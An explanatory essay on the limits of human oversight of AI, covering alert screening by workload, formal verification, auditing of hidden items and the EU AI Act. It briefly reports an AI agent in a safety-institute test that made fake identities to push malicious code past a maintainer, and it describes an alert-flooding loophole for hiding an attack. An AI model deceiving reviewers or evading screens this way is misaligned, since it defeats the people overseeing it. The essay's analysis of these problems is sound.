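Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, consider a reviewer with more urgent things to do. Their example is a sailor who tracks nearby vessels, helps plan the use of weapons, and also monitors a cybersecurity display covering nearly a thousand devices. Some alerts report faults that the crew cannot repair at sea, and others, caused by how the system was installed, never clear. Conklin and colleagues expect the sailor to stop believing the display and then to stop looking at it. The cybersecurity duty is part of their proposal,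 so the scenario is informed but hypothetical.

Many systems choose which cases to send to a person based only on each case's risk, so a busy reviewer gets as many as an idle one. Conklin and colleagues propose estimating the sailor's workload from data that the submarine already records. More than 15 tracked contacts, or three manoeuvres in the past hour, would count as a high load. The AI would then handle more of the low-value alerts itself and show the sailor only the riskiest, sometimes with just a single step of its reasoning. Active communications make an attack more likely, so the AI would lower its threshold for showing alerts during them, even if the sailor was busy.

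This is a sensible response to congestion, but it is untested. Conklin and colleagues call the link between the submarine's data and the quality of human review a hypothesis. The design may also have a loophole, because it counts alerts towards the sailor's load. An attacker who could set off many harmless alerts might make the system hide more alerts, including one for an attack that looked unimportant.

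Alarm research offers little evidence about how well people can oversee a system that tries to deceive them. According to TechTarget's *The human in the loop is falling asleep* (2026), an AI agent in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute created fake online identities and tried, unsuccessfully, to persuade a software maintainer to approve malicious code. A heart monitor can be wrong, but it does not try to exploit the nurse's weaknesses, so the alarm findings could understate how hard it is to oversee a capable agent.

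### The case for letting software check first

AI oversight also has advantages that hospital wards lack. Software can examine every action an agent proposes without tiring, and in Anthropic's approval experiment an automated classifier stopped far more of the dangerous commands than people did. Tony Garcia, the chief information and security officer of the technology company Infineo, told TechTarget that he is building agents to review other agents and keeping people for consequential or irreversible decisions. He uses different models for the two roles, which matters because a second reviewer adds nothing if it has the same blind spots as the first. If two reviewers each miss 10 per cent of dangerous actions and their mistakes are unrelated, only 1 per cent get past both.

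Himmelreich (2026), in *Humans Out of the Loop*, argues against human oversight of systems that advise on decisions. He claims that people mistake hard cases for easy ones and so follow the AI's advice least when it would help most, and that they should therefore commit in advance to defer to it. The argument depends on the AI being better than the person at the hard cases. If the purpose of oversight is to find out whether the AI is reliable, committing to defer means assuming that it is.

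Some outputs need no human reading, because a machine can prove that they have a required property. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) would rather have AI prove its code correct than have people review it. The AI writes a proof, and a small program called a proof checker tests whether each step follows from the definitions and assumptions. If a step fails, the AI has to try again. The checker rejects invalid proofs, so it doesn't matter how often the AI makes things up.

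This method now works on a large scale. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its model Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs concern 239 test programs, which normally look for crashes by feeding a library many different inputs. The proofs establish that for every input under 64 megabytes, not just those a test tries, the program will finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. They hold within a model of a particular type of chip and operating system.

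Keles (2026) reports in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that Claude wrote a billion lines of proof for the project. A person reading one line a second without sleep would need more than 30 years to read them all. Nobody has to read them, so for this property the bottleneck of human review largely disappears.

### What people still have to check

A proof checker cannot check whether people proved the right thing. In an example from *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026), an AI system had to translate into formal language the deliberately false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The correct value is 45. The system restricted x to whole numbers in its translation. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable. A checker would accept the proof, and only someone who read the formal statement would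 notice the problem.

Such errors are common when AI writes the statements as well as the proofs. Tolmach and Klaus report a benchmark in which leading models described existing software in formal language, scoring nearly 100 per cent on syntax but only about 46 per cent on agreement with the real code. In another study, an agent translated graduate-level mathematical statements into formal language. The software's automatic checks passed 89.5 per cent, but only 60.5 per cent were faithful to the original. If both are percentages of all the statements, about a third of those that passed were wrong. AI judges can help, but in a third study they missed a quarter of the faulty specifications. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in arguing that experts are needed, but the figures come from other researchers.

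The 123-library project avoids much of this difficulty. Its proofs are about the compiled programs, so they do not depend on an AI's description of the source code. They all prove the same kind of property, so people can examine one definition of "no crash" and apply it to all 239 test programs. Keles points out that the models of the chip and the operating system still need checking, but that work does not grow with each new library.

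The correct behavior of most software is harder to define. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) concerns programs that run normally but break unwritten rules about how they should behave. Automated tools rarely raise an alarm about these violations. Saxe (2026), in *Even superintelligent AI can’t just fix all the security bugs*, argues that no specification fully captures what people want. For example, a payment program that never crashes can still pay the wrong person. The automatic check in the fly experiment had the same weakness, because it tested only the final numbers and the laboratory also cared about the method.

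### Auditing the screen

When software hides most flags, people no longer have to read them, but someone has to check whether it hides dangerous ones, because nobody sees these misses in normal work. If one hidden item in 10,000 is dangerous, an auditor who picks hidden items at random must examine about 30,000 to have a 95 per cent chance of finding even one. At five minutes each, that would take 2,500 hours. Nearly all the items will be harmless, and people are especially likely to miss threats when threats are rare.

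Screening can reduce the total work of oversight, because audits of the hidden items need not grow in step with the output of AI systems. The sample the auditor needs depends on how often the hidden items are dangerous, and hardly at all on how many there are, so 30,000 would be enough for a million hidden items or a billion. An organisation can also plant dangerous cases and count how many the software hides. A hundred planted cases would quickly give a rough error rate, but only for dangers that somebody had thought of. A team would have to repeat the audits whenever it changed the screening software or the agents.

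Conklin and colleagues include both kinds of protection in their design. The system records every alert it handles alone, and it occasionally makes the sailor review cases it could have handled. These reviews are meant partly to stop the sailor from approving whatever the AI decides. But the system was designed because the sailor lacks time, and the reviews use some of that time, so how often they happen would need to be set carefully.

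Several studies support the claim that screens make mistakes and that people fail to correct them. The evidence includes the figures on faulty specifications, the security exclusions that stayed in place for years, and the approval experiment, in which testers seldom caught what the classifier missed. So far, only argument supports the further claim that audits will use up the available skilled time. Nobody appears to have measured how many hours a good audit of an AI screen takes, or how many planted errors the auditors notice. Keles has the impression that AI has multiplied the amount of formally verified software perhaps a thousandfold, and he worries that expert review cannot keep up.

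### What European law asks of overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the context. As far as is appropriate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for signs that it is going wrong
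- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on automated output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse it
- stop the system safely

This list closely matches the four things that Passi and Singh consider necessary for oversight: knowledge, observation, control and timely intervention. But Article 14 does not mention workload. It sets no limit on cases per person and no minimum time for each, unlike the industrial guides that recommend a maximum rate of alarms. It warns that people may trust a system too much, but not that they may learn to ignore its alerts.

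One provision requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it when a system identifies people at a distance, for example by their faces, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. A second review could catch errors, but it doubles the number of reviews.

Workload may still matter legally. A regulator could argue that someone with five seconds per case cannot oversee a system "effectively". Article 26 also requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them as needed. Whether that support includes enough time is open to interpretation. Passi and Singh argue that any duty to oversee an agent should come with dedicated time, training and staff. They warn that without these, the overseer may be blamed for failures that nobody in that position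 could have prevented. *The Human Oversight Fallacy*, a separate position paper on the Act, accepts that human oversight is necessary but criticises the law's assumptions about human judgement and about what overseers can know.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for systems used in eight sensitive areas, such as employment, education and law enforcement. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 but left the human oversight obligations unchanged. For high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, the duties start in August 2028. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the changes were largely cosmetic and mainly provided more time. Many uses of AI agents, including most ordinary programming, fall outside the high-risk categories,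 so Article 14 will not cover them even then.

### From one team to a whole society

An overloaded team does not prove that society is short of people who can oversee AI. Other people may have time to spare but usually cannot take on that team's work. A nurse on a quiet night shift, for example, cannot assess a flaw in curl.

Separate queues can cause delays even when there are enough people overall. In the earlier queueing example, merging the queues of two reviewers who are each busy 90 per cent of the time would cut the average time to finish an alert from 100 minutes to about 53, with the same staff and number of alerts. Merging the queues would help less if each reviewer needed local knowledge. For example, an outside analyst would not have known that the most persistent "attacker" at the Illinois supercomputing centre was a scanner that one of its staff had set up.

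Some reviewers serve many organisations. Conklin and colleagues propose letting a submarine pass doubtful alerts to a team of specialists on shore. Boats that shared a team could delay one another, especially if a crisis made them all send alerts at once. But a boat that is deep and avoiding transmissions can't reach the shore, so its sailor could be overwhelmed while the specialists had nothing to do. The paper does not estimate how many boats one shore team could support.

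There are also few people who can judge whether a formal specification is right or fix a flaw in the Linux kernel, and AI-generated work from many companies reaches them at the same time. A general shortage is most plausible in such fields. To demonstrate one, researchers would need to find backlogs growing in many organisations that recruit from the same specialists, together with rising pay or unfilled posts. Curl's backlog is weaker evidence, because more money might shorten it without adding experts, by letting the existing maintainers spend more of their week on reviews.
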